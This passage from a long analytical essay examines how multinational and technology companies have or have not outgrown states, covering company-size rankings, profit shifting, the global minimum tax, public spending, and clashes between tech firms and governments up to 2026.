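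Doing most of its business abroad does not make a firm stateless, however. Nestlé makes almost all its sales outside Switzerland, but it is still a Swiss company, with its headquarters there and obligations under Swiss law. Firms that do most of their business at home can also put pressure on governments. If a carmaker does 80 per cent of its business at home but can credibly threaten to build its next factory abroad, the threat may be enough to win a subsidy. Hirst and Thompson's data on where firms operated do not measure this bargaining power, which depends on where firms could move.

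In *The Myth of the Powerless State* (1998), the Australian political scientist Linda Weiss argued that writers on globalisation treated all states as equally weak, when some were much better than others at helping their industries adapt. Japan, Taiwan and Germany had officials or institutions that could share information with firms, organise finance and spread the risk of new technology. Taiwan's government, for example, put up nearly half the money to found the chip maker TSMC in 1987. Weiss also suspected that politicians exaggerated their own helplessness to excuse unpopular decisions.

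Weiss's timing was unlucky, because South Korea, one of her models of a capable state, needed an enormous international rescue in late 1997. She replied that Korea's government had been dismantling its controls over industry and foreign borrowing for several years before the crisis, so the failure came from giving up capacity. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the government gave that capacity up. Pressure from foreign banks, Korea's own conglomerates and other governments played some part, which is the kind of pressure Strange had in mind.

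Stephen Krasner, an American political scientist, disputed the assumption that states were losing a sovereignty they had once enjoyed. In *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy* (1999) he argued that rulers had always broken the rules of sovereignty, or let others break them, when it suited them. In 1878, for example, the great powers refused to recognise new Balkan states unless they promised equal treatment for religious minorities. After the Ottoman Empire defaulted on its debts, its foreign creditors set up an administration in 1881 that employed thousands of people to collect several of the empire's taxes directly.

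The Ottoman case is more extreme than anything Ohmae or Strange described, because private lenders were performing a basic function of the state on its own territory. It also shows the limits of Krasner's reply, since sovereignty that was incomplete in 1881 could still have become less complete in the 1990s. Krasner accepted, according to Kobrin, that states lose bargaining power when technology lets firms operate without access to territory, though he saw no sign that state control was eroding further.

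Gilpin accepted more of the globalisers' evidence than the other critics did. He reported that currency trading had reached about 1.5 trillion dollars a day by the late 1990s, sixty times the daily value of world exports. That comparison somewhat overstates the traders' importance, since banks sell the same dollars to one another repeatedly. He agreed that governments were very vulnerable to speculators, and that finance was the only part of the economy that had really become global.

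He thought most national economies were still largely self-contained, and that most American firms competed mainly with other American firms. Governments wrote the rules under which markets worked, and the big powers were unlikely to let markets alone determine how wealth and power were distributed. He also pointed out that Japan and West Germany had grown rich through trade while American forces protected them. If security worries returned, governments would care more about who made what.

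Part of Gilpin's reply rests on the assumption that the state is the principal actor, which he says is a philosophical position that evidence can neither prove nor disprove. His expectation about security, however, can be tested against later events, which have mostly supported it.

### Vernon's forecast of a backlash

Governments had stopped seizing foreign firms and started courting them, and Strange and Vernon disagreed about whether this would last. Strange thought the change was permanent. Eden's *Thinking Globally Acting Locally* summarises Strange's argument that it came from lasting changes in technology and finance, not merely from the debts of poor countries. Vernon noticed that even in the 1980s the United States had moved the other way. A 1988 law, the Exon-Florio amendment, let the president block foreign takeovers on national security grounds.

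Vernon called his last book *In the Hurricane's Eye* (1998) because he thought firms and states were in a quiet spell between two storms. According to Eden, he had decided by 1995 that the calm was ending. He still expected trouble in host countries, especially where governments had sold politically sensitive industries to foreigners, but he saw a new danger in the multinationals' home countries. As the United States, Europe and Japan became more exposed to foreign competition, he expected unions, local governments and other groups losing from it to blame the multinationals, the most obvious winners. He expected the multinationals to respond by banding together against any agreement that restricted open markets.

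The economist Dani Rodrik had described the grievance a year earlier, in work that Eden and Lenway (2001) summarise. A company can move a shirt factory from North Carolina to Honduras, but most of its workers cannot follow. The owners can use this when they negotiate wages, so the workers bear more of the risk. Meanwhile, governments were shrinking the welfare programmes that had protected people from such shocks. Vernon had some early evidence. In the late 1990s Congress refused to give President Clinton the usual authority to negotiate trade agreements, and Chile's entry into the North American free trade area fell through. In late 1999, a few months after Vernon died, protesters disrupted a World Trade Organization meeting in Seattle, and the governments failed to start a new round of talks.

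The backlash against globalisation then seemed to fade. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and foreign investment kept growing. That changed in 2016, when Britain voted to leave the European Union and Donald Trump won the American presidency on a promise to protect industry from imports. In 2018 his government put tariffs on steel, aluminium and a large share of Chinese goods, and President Biden kept most of them. In 2025 Trump imposed tariffs on nearly every trading partner, raising the average American rate from between 2 and 3 per cent to more than 10, its highest level in about eighty years. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency law he had used for many of them did not authorise tariffs, and he turned to other laws. The companies that won the case, including a maker of educational toys and a wine importer, relied on the courts, which are themselves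 part of the state, to overrule the president.

Governments also became much choosier about foreign owners, although Ohmae had predicted around 1990 that a company's nationality would soon be irrelevant. The United States strengthened its screening law in 2018, and the European Union and Britain adopted new rules over the next few years. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel agreed to buy U.S. Steel for about 15 billion dollars, the steelworkers' union opposed the sale, and Biden blocked it in January 2025 on security grounds, although Japan is a close ally. Trump allowed it that June, after the companies gave the American government a special share that lets it veto decisions such as moving the headquarters.

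Subsidies returned at the same time. A 2022 American law set aside 39 billion dollars for chip factories and barred companies that took the money from expanding advanced production in China for ten years. In August 2025 the government turned some of its grants to Intel into a stake of about 10 per cent in the company. A home government was using its money to restrict where multinationals could invest, which is hard to reconcile with Strange's view that liberal treatment of these firms was permanent.

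Vernon's main prediction therefore held up well. The backlash came in the home countries, with support from unions and declining industrial areas, and it produced the kind of restrictions he feared. He was also right to worry that host countries might see new Asian multinationals as agents of their home governments, as American officials came to see the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. A forecaster in 1998 who extended the trend of the previous fifteen years would have missed all of this.

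He was less accurate about timing and blame. He expected relations to sour in the early years of the new century, but policy took nearly two decades to turn. He also expected people to treat multinationals as the main culprits, but many politicians blamed China, immigrants or their predecessors' trade deals, and offered firms money to come home. He said little about the rivalry between the United States and China, which explains much of the policy on chips, though he did argue that governments would need to broaden their idea of national security to include technology.

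The multinationals did try to defend open markets, as he had predicted. The US Chamber of Commerce and most large business groups opposed the tariffs of 2018 and 2025 but failed to stop them. Some firms did well individually. Apple promised in August 2025 to invest another $100 billion in the United States, and Trump said that companies making such commitments would be exempt from a planned tariff on chips. Large firms had enough influence at home to obtain a deep cut in American corporation tax in 2017, but not enough to keep the trade policy that most of them had built their businesses around.

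## Company size, tax and public spending since 1980

Korten relied on a ranking that compared companies' sales with countries' GDP. This kind of ranking became much more famous a few years after his book, when *Top 200* (Anderson and Cavanagh, 2000) reported in December 2000 that 51 of the world's 100 largest economies were corporations and 49 were countries. Anderson and Cavanagh worked at the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing research group in Washington. By their count, General Motors was bigger than Denmark and IBM was bigger than Singapore. The count of 51 corporations spread quickly through the movement against globalisation. If it was right, the prediction that firms would outweigh states had already partly come true.

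### General Motors and Denmark

Suppose a steelmaker sells 50 dollars' worth of wire to a tyre company, which uses it in a set of tyres that it sells to a carmaker for 200 dollars. The carmaker puts the tyres on a car and sells it for 10,000 dollars. The three companies' sales add up to 10,250 dollars, a total that counts the wire three times. GDP counts the wire once because it includes only the value each company adds, which is 50 dollars for the steelmaker, 150 for the tyre company and 9,800 for the carmaker, or 10,000 dollars in all.

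De Grauwe and Camerman (2002), in *How Big Are the Big Multinational Companies?*, redid the ranking using value added, which is a firm's sales minus what it pays its suppliers. They calculated it by adding together wages, depreciation and profit before tax. In 2000, General Motors had sales of $184.6 billion and value added of $42.2 billion. Most of the difference was the work of other companies. Denmark's GDP that year was $160.8 billion, about four times General Motors' value added.

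Few companies published enough detail to calculate their value added. De Grauwe and Camerman calculated it for five of the ten largest and found that it averaged 25 per cent of sales. They applied that ratio to every industrial company on *Fortune* magazine's list of the world's 500 largest firms, and used 35 per cent for service companies. The resulting ranking had 63 countries and 37 companies in the top 100. Only two companies made the top 50, Wal-Mart in 44th place and Exxon in 48th. The 50 largest companies together produced 4.5 per cent as much as the 50 largest countries.

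The five companies were three carmakers and two oil companies, a thin basis for estimating the others, and De Grauwe and Camerman called the method "rather crude". It works badly for firms that mainly resell what they buy. The 37 include six Japanese trading houses, each credited with 35 per cent of its sales, although such firms keep only a few cents of each dollar of sales. They also include Enron, in 77th place, which reported the full value of the gas and electricity it traded as sales and had gone bankrupt the month before the paper came out.

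The true number of companies was therefore probably lower than 37. UNCTAD's *Are Transnationals Bigger Than Countries?* (2002) put it at 29 for the same year, using much the same definition. But UNCTAD's figure for General Motors, 56 billion dollars according to UN News' *Nearly 30 transnational corporations richer than many nations, UN study finds*, was a third higher than De Grauwe and Camerman's. Part of the gap may come from differences in how the two estimates treated benefits such as pensions and health insurance, which were very large at General Motors.

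The Australian economist John Quiggin thought that using value added instead of sales could overcorrect. A big manufacturer often has suppliers that sell only to it and follow its instructions. Quiggin's *Factoid watch* pointed out that these suppliers' work appears in the manufacturer's sales but not in its value added, although for most purposes it belongs with the manufacturer. Anderson and Cavanagh reported that Chrysler bought almost all its parts, from brakes to seats. Value added is the right figure to compare with GDP, but it understates how much production a company directs.

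### Newer rankings

In 2016 the campaign groups Global Justice Now and Oxfam ranked governments and companies together by revenue and found that 69 of the top 100 were companies. *Top 100 Economies* (Martins, 2026) repeated the exercise and found 67, the largest being Walmart, which ranked thirteenth behind twelve countries with revenue of 681 billion dollars. Comparing revenues avoids mixing sales with GDP, but a government can spend its tax receipts more or less as it decides, while Walmart has to pass most of its receipts on to its suppliers.

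Many of the companies on the list also belong to states. Nineteen of the 67 are Chinese, and the highest-ranked of these, State Grid, is the government's electricity network. Saudi Aramco, with 480 billion dollars, ranks sixteen places above Saudi Arabia, with 332 billion. The Saudi government owns nearly all of Aramco and gets most of its income from the company, so Aramco's higher rank does not mean it has outgrown the state.

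Magazines now often compare companies' market value with countries' GDP. Fortune (2026) calculated that the chip maker Nvidia was worth more than Japan's GDP and would be the world's fourth-largest economy if it were a country. But market value is the price investors put on all the profits they expect a company ever to make, while GDP is what a country produces in one year. Comparing the two is like comparing the price of a house with a family's annual income.

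The consulting firm Tellusant has the newest ranking by value added. Canback, in *Comparing Country and Company Size*, reckons that Amazon would have come 63rd among countries in 2025, just below Ethiopia and Venezuela and just above Finland. This ranking can't be compared with the one that put Wal-Mart 44th in 2000. Finland's economy is far larger than Ethiopia's at market exchange rates, so Canback must have adjusted GDP for local prices, which makes poor countries look bigger beside a company. Tellusant's *America's Largest Enterprises in 2025* also explains that its value added is roughly gross profit, which for a carmaker leaves out the wages of assembly-line workers. Amazon went from fifth place among American companies to first after changing an accounting practice in 2024.

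| Data for | Company measure | Country measure | Companies in top 100 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Value added | GDP | 24 | UNCTAD |
| 1999 | Sales | GDP | 51 | Anderson and Cavanagh |
| 2000 | Value added | GDP | 29 | UNCTAD |
| 2000 | Value added, estimated from sales | GDP | 37 | De Grauwe and Camerman |
| 2016 ranking | Sales | Government revenue | 69 | Martins |
| 2026 ranking | Sales | Government revenue | 67 | Martins |

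### Growth at the top

The predictions of the 1960s and 1970s were mostly about growth, so the trend matters more than the ranking in any one year. De Grauwe and Camerman could not calculate value added for 1980, so they compared the inflation-adjusted sales of the 50 largest industrial companies in 1980 and 2000, and found that world GDP had grown slightly faster. Quiggin suspected that more subcontracting might have hidden some of the companies' growth, but it shouldn't have reduced their sales, because a carmaker that buys its seats instead of making them still sells the same cars for the same money.

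A bigger weakness is that the comparison leaves out banks, insurers and shops. It therefore misses Wal-Mart, whose sales rose from 4.7 billion dollars in 1983 to 166.8 billion in 1999. Anderson and Cavanagh included such companies and found that the sales of the 200 largest firms grew from 25.0 to 27.5 per cent of the size of world GDP between those years, which they reported as a sign of rising corporate power. But service companies' share of those sales rose from 33.8 to 46.7 per cent. Multiplying these figures shows that the industrial giants' sales fell from about 16.5 to 14.7 per cent of the size of world GDP, while the service giants' sales rose from 8.5 to 12.8 per cent. Some of this change is only reclassification, since General Electric moved from industry to services when its finance business grew large enough. The two studies don't really conflict, because the first covered only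 industrial companies, whose sales were shrinking relative to world GDP.

UNCTAD's figures, which are based on value added, suggest that the 100 largest multinationals' share of world GDP rose modestly, from 3.5 per cent in 1990 to 4.3 per cent in 2000. The share of the top 50 fell slightly over the decade, so all of the increase came from companies ranked 51st to 100th. If the top 100's share had kept growing at that rate, it would have reached half of world output by about 2120. These companies were nothing like the super-giants that Howard Perlmutter expected within a decade or so.

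Walmart's share of the world economy seems to have changed little since 2000. If value added is estimated at 35 per cent of sales, Walmart's was 67.7 billion dollars in 2000, about 0.2 per cent of world GDP. The latest sales in Martins's list give 238 billion, also about 0.2 per cent of a world economy of roughly 111 trillion. The 35 per cent is surely too high for a supermarket, but it is too high in both years, so the comparison should still roughly hold.

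Brookings' *Global Goliaths* (2021) uses a longer data series for the United States and shows that American multinationals' share of the country's private employment and investment has hardly changed in four decades. The share of their workers employed abroad rose from about a fifth in the early 1980s to about a third by 2017. This pattern fits the prediction that production would cross borders, but goes against the prediction that a few companies would take over the economy.

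### Size and power

De Grauwe and Camerman cautioned that this evidence reveals little about power. A company that makes an advanced chip nobody else can make may have more leverage over a government than Walmart, whose customers can shop elsewhere. They found the evidence on companies' power over prices inconclusive. Telephone monopolies had broken up in most countries, but Microsoft had taken over much of the software market.

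They measured political power indirectly, by turnover among the largest companies, reasoning that a firm needs years at the top to build political connections. Only about half of the largest industrial companies of 1980 were still on the list in 2000, which they took as good news. Anderson and Cavanagh found nearly the same thing, with 103 of the top 200 firms of 1983 still there in 1999, but presented it as stability.

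Turnover in the top 50 isn't a good measure of political power. A company that slips from 45th to 60th still has its lobbyists, and Mobil left the list by merging with Exxon, which hardly made the combined company weaker. Turnover also doesn't limit the power of big firms as a group, even though it limits individual firms. Anderson and Cavanagh counted 94 of the top 200 with lobbying offices on or near K Street in Washington, and if one of those firms fails, another can lobby in its place.

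### Lower taxes on larger profits

Tax is a better place to look for who wins when firms and governments clash, because both want the same money. Wier and Zucman (2022) report in *Global Profit Shifting, 1975-2019* that governments roughly halved their official corporate tax rates between 1980 and the late 2010s. The average rate companies actually paid worldwide fell less, from 23 per cent of profits in 1975 to 17 per cent in 2019, and corporate tax revenue held up despite the lower rates.

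Governments collected about 3.2 per cent of world income in corporate tax in both 1975 and 2019. The share of profits they took fell from 23 to 17 per cent, but profits rose from 14 to 19 per cent of world income, and companies kept nearly all of the increase. At the 1975 rate, governments would have collected about 4.4 per cent of world income in 2019, a third more than they did. Whether this counts as a defeat for states depends on whether their 2019 revenue is compared with what they collected in 1975 or with what the old rate would have raised.

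The fall in tax rates is good evidence for the loss of autonomy that Kindleberger and Ball expected. Governments could still legally set any rate they liked, but one after another they chose a lower one, partly because they feared that investment would go elsewhere. Many of the politicians who cut the rates also believed that lower taxes were good for growth.

### Profits in tax havens

Firms also moved profits on paper, either through patent fees, like those the medicine company paid its Irish subsidiary, or through loans between their own subsidiaries. For example, a subsidiary in Germany can borrow from a sister company in Luxembourg at a high interest rate, and the interest reduces the German profit.

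Nobody records such transfers as profit shifting, so Wier and Zucman estimated them by comparing profits with wages. In Ireland in 2015, local firms made about 50 cents of profit for each euro they paid in wages, while foreign-owned firms made about 8 euros. They treated the difference, about 7.50 euros per euro of wages, as profit that really arose in other countries. In countries that aren't tax havens, foreign firms were slightly less profitable than local ones.

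By this method, multinationals shifted less than 2 per cent of their foreign profits to havens in the 1970s, about 20 per cent by 1998, and 37 per cent (969 billion dollars) in 2019. The resulting tax loss rose from almost nothing to 10 per cent of all corporate tax revenue. Wier and Zucman thought the profits of the big American technology companies might explain a jump after 2010. Profit shifting stopped growing around 2015, when governments began to tighten their rules together, but it did not decline. The EU Tax Observatory estimated that firms shifted about 1 trillion dollars in 2022, according to Agence Europe's *EU Tax Observatory deplores increase in transfer of profits by multinational companies*. The estimates for the early decades are less reliable than the later ones because they rest on the assumption that American firms always did half of the shifting.

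The estimated amount of profit shifted to havens is also in doubt. *More Is Not Always Better* (Koch, Rehrl and Spengel, 2026) reviews work by Blouin and Robinson, who found that much of this research counts some profits twice. Suppose a holding company in a haven owns a factory in Germany that earns 10 million euros. Official statistics can record the 10 million in Germany and again in the haven, as income from owning the factory. The haven then appears to have attracted 10 million euros of profit, although none has moved. The ranking with 51 corporations also counts the same money twice.

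Correcting for double counting cut one estimate of the American government's tax losses in 2012 from between 77 and 111 billion dollars to about 11 billion. In a rougher comparison, it halved the estimate of profits shifted worldwide. Brookings found that havens accounted for nearly half of American multinationals' foreign profits in 2016 but less than a tenth of their foreign employees, though double counting may affect that finding too. But studies of confidential tax returns in Britain and Austria suggest that published accounts hide some of the shifting. If the true share of profits shifted in 2019 were 18 per cent instead of 37, it would still be far above the share in the 1970s. Some of that rise could also be double counting, because companies now use many more holding companies than they did in the 1970s.

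Profit shifting also varies considerably by nationality. About 82 per cent of large German multinationals have a subsidiary in a tax haven, but they report only 9 per cent of their worldwide profits in havens. By one estimate, American firms report 54 per cent of their foreign profits there.

The profit-shifting figures come closest in this section to supporting the claim that firms escape the law, but the firms are only moving profits from one state's tax system to another's. When a multinational shifts profits from Italy to Ireland, it keeps the difference between the two countries' tax rates. Wier and Zucman estimate that shifted profits supplied 59 per cent of Ireland's corporate tax revenue in 2019. Murray described this mismatch between the territory of the firm and the territory of the government, and in taxation he was right to expect it to get worse.

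### The global minimum tax

In 2021 more than 135 countries and territories agreed that any multinational with sales above 750 million euros should pay at least 15 per cent on its profits in each country where it operates. The rule does not need the consent of tax havens to work. Suppose a German company earns 100 million euros on an island that charges it nothing. The island can collect the missing 15 million itself. If it doesn't, Germany can collect it from the parent company. If Germany hadn't adopted the rule, other countries where the company does business could collect it instead. An allowance for wages and buildings reduces the sum where the company has a real business. Since the company pays in any case, the island gains nothing by keeping its tax rate at zero and loses 15 million.

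The rules began to apply in 2024, and most EU countries, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea have adopted them. According to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*, President Trump withdrew the United States, home of the largest multinationals, from the agreement in January 2025, complaining of "extraterritorial jurisdiction over American income". Europeans had made a similar complaint against the United States in the pipeline dispute of 1982. Trump also threatened to retaliate, and in January 2026 the other countries agreed to a compromise.

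The compromise took effect on 1 January 2026, although some governments need up to a year to change their laws, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OECD Says ‘Side-by-Side’ Deal Will be Applied Jan. 1 by Nations* (2026). It exempts American companies from two of the three rules, the one applied through the parent company's country and the one that lets third countries collect. Under the remaining rule, a country may still tax the profits that an American company reports there. The Cayman Islands has no such tax, so profits there face only the American minimum, which Koch and colleagues estimate at roughly 12.6 to 14 per cent. Chinese firms will also escape most of the tax, and Brazil is asking for an arrangement of its own.

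Early receipts have been small in some places. Forecasters had expected the tax to raise 155 to 192 billion dollars a year worldwide. Koch and colleagues cite a survey-based estimate of only 700 million euros from all German multinationals for 2024. The Swiss government had expected between 1 and 2.5 billion francs, but the accounting firm Deloitte estimated less than 200 million. Koch and colleagues conclude that the revenue may not justify the paperwork, and they want the EU to simplify its rules.

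German companies are a poor guide to the total because they shift relatively little profit. Ireland, which hosts many American companies, expects 5 billion euros from the top-up tax next year and 3 billion a year in the longer term (The Irish Times, *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year*, 2026). Saudi Arabia will start charging its own top-up tax in January 2027 (Ata, *Saudi Arabia to introduce 15% minimum tax on multinational companies from 2027*, 2026). Much of the money is going to countries that used to offer low rates, as the tax's design encourages, and little to the countries the profits came from.

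This is one reason why poorer countries, led by Nigeria and the African Group at the United Nations, want a separate UN tax treaty. Negotiators are meeting in Nairobi until 10 December 2026 and hope to finish in 2027. The United States has said it will reject the result. *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) cites an estimate that lower-income countries lose 47 billion dollars a year to tax abuse by companies and rich individuals, equal to 49 per cent of their public health budgets, compared with 9 per cent for rich countries. The estimate comes from the Tax Justice Network, which campaigns for the treaty. The worldwide total behind it probably has the same uncertainties as the other estimates, but the contrast between rich and poor countries is more reliable than the totals.

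The minimum tax is evidence against Strange's doubt that states could still act together on such matters, and it partly supports Gilpin's view that the strongest states would bend the rules to suit themselves. American companies got their exemption because their government threatened other governments, not because they exploited gaps between jurisdictions. The companies certainly benefited, but Trump objected to foreign taxes on Americans in general, so it is hard to say whether the companies were directing the government or the other way round.

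### Public spending

Governments in the rich countries have not become poorer relative to GDP, which counts against the idea that multinationals have drained the state. Their spending averaged a little under 30 per cent of GDP in 1960 and a little over 40 per cent in 1980, and it has mostly stayed above 40 per cent since. Between the early 1970s and 2024, it rose from about 40 per cent to about 57 per cent in France and from a little over 30 per cent to a little under 40 per cent in the United States. Sweden's spending fell from about two-thirds of GDP in 1993, at the depth of a banking crisis, to about half, which is still high. Tax revenue in the OECD countries has risen from a little under 30 per cent of GDP in the mid-1970s to about 34 per cent.

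Profit shifting had so little effect on these totals because corporate tax was never a large part of them. Anderson and Cavanagh reported that it made up about 8 per cent of all tax in the OECD countries for most of the 1980s and 1990s. At that share, losing a tenth of corporate tax would reduce total tax revenue by less than 1 per cent. Governments get most of their money from taxes on wages and spending, which are much harder to move to a tax haven than profits.

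These figures contradict the strongest predictions, such as Miller's obsolescent state and Ohmae's "bit actors". They support Bill Warren's 1971 argument that the state and the multinational firm could grow at the same time. The fast growth in spending did end around 1980, just as governments were freeing the movement of money, which could be taken as evidence that the state was in retreat. But spending had risen by half in twenty years and could not have kept rising at that rate for long, with or without multinationals.

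Spending is also a poor measure of how freely a government can act. Much of the increase since 1980 went to pensions and health care for ageing populations, which governments had promised long before and could not easily refuse. Strange's complaint that states were providing welfare less well could be right for an individual pensioner or unemployed worker even as total spending rose. Because governments cut tax rates on company profits and kept spending, workers and shoppers paid a larger share of the cost than they would have at 1975 rates.

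## Technology platforms and AI companies as rivals to states, 2013 to 2026

The prediction returned for a third time, now about technology companies, while governments in rich countries were spending as much as ever. Its best-known proponent is Ian Bremmer, an American political scientist who founded the consulting firm Eurasia Group. His 2021 *Foreign Affairs* article "The Technopolar Moment" argued that a handful of technology companies rivalled states for influence over world affairs. He wrote, as quoted in The Week, that they "exercise a form of sovereignty" over digital space, and he thought regulators could not reach them there.

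### Sovereignty over digital space

In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, Bremmer contrasts technology companies with earlier powerful firms such as the East India Company and Exxon. The earlier firms worked in physical territory and through governments, whereas technology companies had built the space they operated in and wrote its rules. Governments also depended on technology companies for cloud computing, payments and security. As an example, Bremmer said that Microsoft discovered the 2020 Russian break-in at American government agencies before the National Security Agency did. Another company, FireEye, actually raised the alarm, which supports his point just as well.

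Bremmer's main evidence came from January 2021, when a crowd of Donald Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol. Within days, Facebook and Twitter had suspended Trump's accounts, and Amazon, Apple and Google had cut off Parler, a social network that some of the rioters used. Bremmer contrasted the companies' response with that of Congress and the courts, which he called powerless. That was a little unfair, since the House of Representatives impeached Trump a week after the riot. But the companies had acted faster, and the Senate acquitted him.

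The companies had no legal sovereignty. Facebook could ban Trump because American law lets a private business choose what it publishes. In 2021 Texas and Florida passed laws to stop large platforms from removing users for their opinions, and the companies had to challenge them in court. In 2024 the Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts, though most of the justices thought the Constitution protects a platform's choices about its main feed. The companies had considerable control over their users, but it depended on a right that a court could have read more narrowly.

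Trump also sued the companies over the bans, and most lawyers thought he would lose. In 2025, after he had won the presidency again and the companies had good reasons to want his goodwill, Meta (which owns Facebook), X (formerly Twitter) and YouTube settled for a total of about $60 million.

Bremmer hedged his argument more than its title suggests. He wrote that companies are "state creations" whose servers, staff and money sit in territory that some state controls, so governments could rein them in if they chose to. He expected the outcome to depend partly on which of three kinds of company prevailed. Some wanted to sell to the whole world without government interference, others made their money abroad but served their home state, and the "techno-utopians", led by founders such as Elon Musk, hoped to see the nation state replaced.

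Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, replied in *Foreign Policy* that states were likely to prevail. Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021) quotes the core of his case. Walt argues that people want states of their own, as the growing number of states since 1945 suggests, and that in an emergency they turn to the government, not to the head of Apple. States decide when to go to war, and their citizens mostly fight. Governments gave companies limited liability. The Chinese company Huawei suddenly could not buy the chips it needed because the American government had blocked the sales.

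Walt was answering the strongest reading of Bremmer, in which companies replace states. His points about loyalty and force mostly don't address the weaker claim, that states are losing autonomy and control, because citizens can be loyal to a government that has little idea how to regulate an advertising auction. The Huawei case does bear on the weaker claim. It showed that a government could wreck much of a large company's phone business, but that government was a foreign one, and Huawei's own could not prevent the damage. Alex Pentland, an MIT professor commenting on Walt's article, thought the choice between states and technology was a false one, since China could not govern as thoroughly as it does without its technology.

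### Emails in Dublin

The companies' clashes with governments are a better test than either man's general argument. In an early case, in December 2013, a federal magistrate in New York ordered Microsoft to hand over a customer's emails for a drug investigation. Microsoft refused to produce the emails, which it kept on a server in Dublin, and argued that the US government should ask the Irish government for help under an existing treaty.

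Microsoft lost in 2014 but won on appeal in 2016 because the 1986 law behind the order did not mention data held abroad. The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018. A month later Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires American providers to hand over data they control wherever they store it. The court then dropped the case, and the government got the emails. Microsoft had supported the new law, which gave it clearer rules and lets companies object in some circumstances when an order would break another country's laws.

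Kobrin had thought around 2000 that companies selling online might no longer need states to grant them access to territory. But the CLOUD Act relies on companies being unable to leave their home territory. American officials can obtain data from a server in Ireland because Microsoft's headquarters are near Seattle, just as the Treasury reached Fruehauf's French factory through its American parent in 1965. European states lost control of data held by American companies. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French senator under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's agreement.

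European courts and regulators limited the transfer of personal data to America. After Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, revealed in 2013 how much data the United States collected from internet companies, the EU's highest court twice struck down agreements that let companies send Europeans' data there. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta 1.2 billion euros for continuing to send it. Two months later the EU approved a new agreement with Washington, which ended the dispute between the governments and made the transfers lawful again.

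### China's technology companies

China's government acted much faster. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, gave a speech criticising Chinese financial regulators. His payments company, Ant Group, was about to sell shares worth more than $34 billion in what would have been the largest initial public offering in history. The authorities stopped the sale two days before trading was due to start. In April 2021 they fined Alibaba the equivalent of $2.8 billion, and Ma largely disappeared from public life.

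That summer the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York against the wishes of Chinese regulators. Within days the regulators ordered the country's app stores to remove its app. Didi left the New York exchange the next year and paid a fine of about $1.2 billion. The Chinese state also took 1 per cent stakes in subsidiaries of companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, and these stakes gave it special rights over the subsidiaries. The American government's special share in U.S. Steel works in a similar way.

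The state clearly prevailed, but Alibaba lost more than two-thirds of its market value in two years and investors grew wary of Chinese technology companies in general. From about 2023 the government was trying to reassure them, and in February 2025 President Xi Jinping held a televised meeting with technology executives, including Ma. Nothing in the episode suggests that an online business is inherently harder to govern than a steelworks. An app store can remove an app in an hour, and Alibaba's warehouses, customers and founder were all in China.

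### European fines and digital rules

The European Union has no technology companies of the same size, so it has had to regulate foreign ones. Between 2017 and 2019 the European Commission fined Google 8.25 billion euros in three competition cases, though the EU's courts later cancelled one fine and reduced another. In September 2025 it fined Google another 2.95 billion euros for favouring its own services in online advertising. Google's parent company, Alphabet, recently made $132 billion in annual profit, so the 2025 fine took about ten days to earn.

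The Digital Services Act, on illegal and harmful content, and the Digital Markets Act, on market power, both date from 2022 and allow larger penalties, of up to 6 and 10 per cent of a company's worldwide sales respectively. Both also specify in advance what companies must do. Since March 2024 Apple has had to let people in the EU install apps from rival app stores. Apple introduced new fees with the change, the Commission fined it 500 million euros in 2025 over related restrictions, and Apple changed its terms again. The EU had less trouble with an older kind of rule, a requirement that phones use a common charging port by the end of 2024. Apple gave up its own design worldwide in 2023.

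Companies can resist in some ways. Apple has withheld several new features from European customers, saying EU rules would force it to weaken their security. Google still handles about nine in ten European searches. The EU has found it much easier to change how these companies behave in Europe than to give them competitors.

Other states have resisted EU enforcement more strongly than the companies have. After the September 2025 fine, President Trump threatened trade measures against the EU. In December 2025 the Commission imposed its first fine under the Digital Services Act, 120 million euros on Musk's X, and the State Department then barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most associated with the law, from entering the United States. The American steel and car companies of the 1960s could count on similar help. This support is better evidence for Robert Gilpin's view that American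 firms abroad depended on American power than for the idea that firms have outgrown states.

### Satellites over Crimea

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 produced the best evidence for Bremmer's argument. Ukraine risked losing its communications, and within days Musk's SpaceX had sent terminals for its satellite internet service, Starlink. Later that year Ukraine asked Musk to extend coverage to Russian-occupied Crimea so that naval drones could attack Russian warships there. Musk refused because he feared the attack would escalate the war, and according to Bremmer's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, the Pentagon could not change his mind.

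Musk, a private citizen, had decided whether a country at war could carry out an attack, so SpaceX clearly prevailed over Ukraine. Whether it prevailed over the United States is less certain. Musk later said that American sanctions on Crimea prevented SpaceX from offering service there without permission, and that he would have turned it on if the president had ordered him to. That claim is untested because no such order came, but a president has legal powers to direct companies' production in an emergency. In 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract for Starlink in Ukraine, so the service no longer depended only on Musk's generosity.

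Ukraine was weak in the same way as a government that has a radio factory but needs new designs. It had thousands of Starlink terminals on its soil, but they were useless without the satellites that SpaceX ran from America, so seizing them would have gained it nothing. A country in that position needs its own satellites or a second supplier.

Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, worries about the same kind of dependence on AI. In *The AI Balance of Power*, he suggests that companies could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over tax or regulation. So far the known cut-offs have mostly followed other governments' decisions. In July 2025, for example, Microsoft stopped serving the partly Russian-owned Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy after the EU sanctioned it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the service within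 days.

### Bremmer's revisions

In August 2023 Bremmer extended his argument to AI in an article with Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of DeepMind and then head of Inflection AI, which is republished in Suleyman (2023), *The AI power paradox*. They argued that outside China a few companies controlled what AI models could do, who could use them and where, and that only these companies understood the models. They also argued that models were improving so fast that rules would be out of date before they applied. They expected these companies to largely determine the course of AI for at least the next few years, "regardless of what policymakers in Brussels or Washington do".

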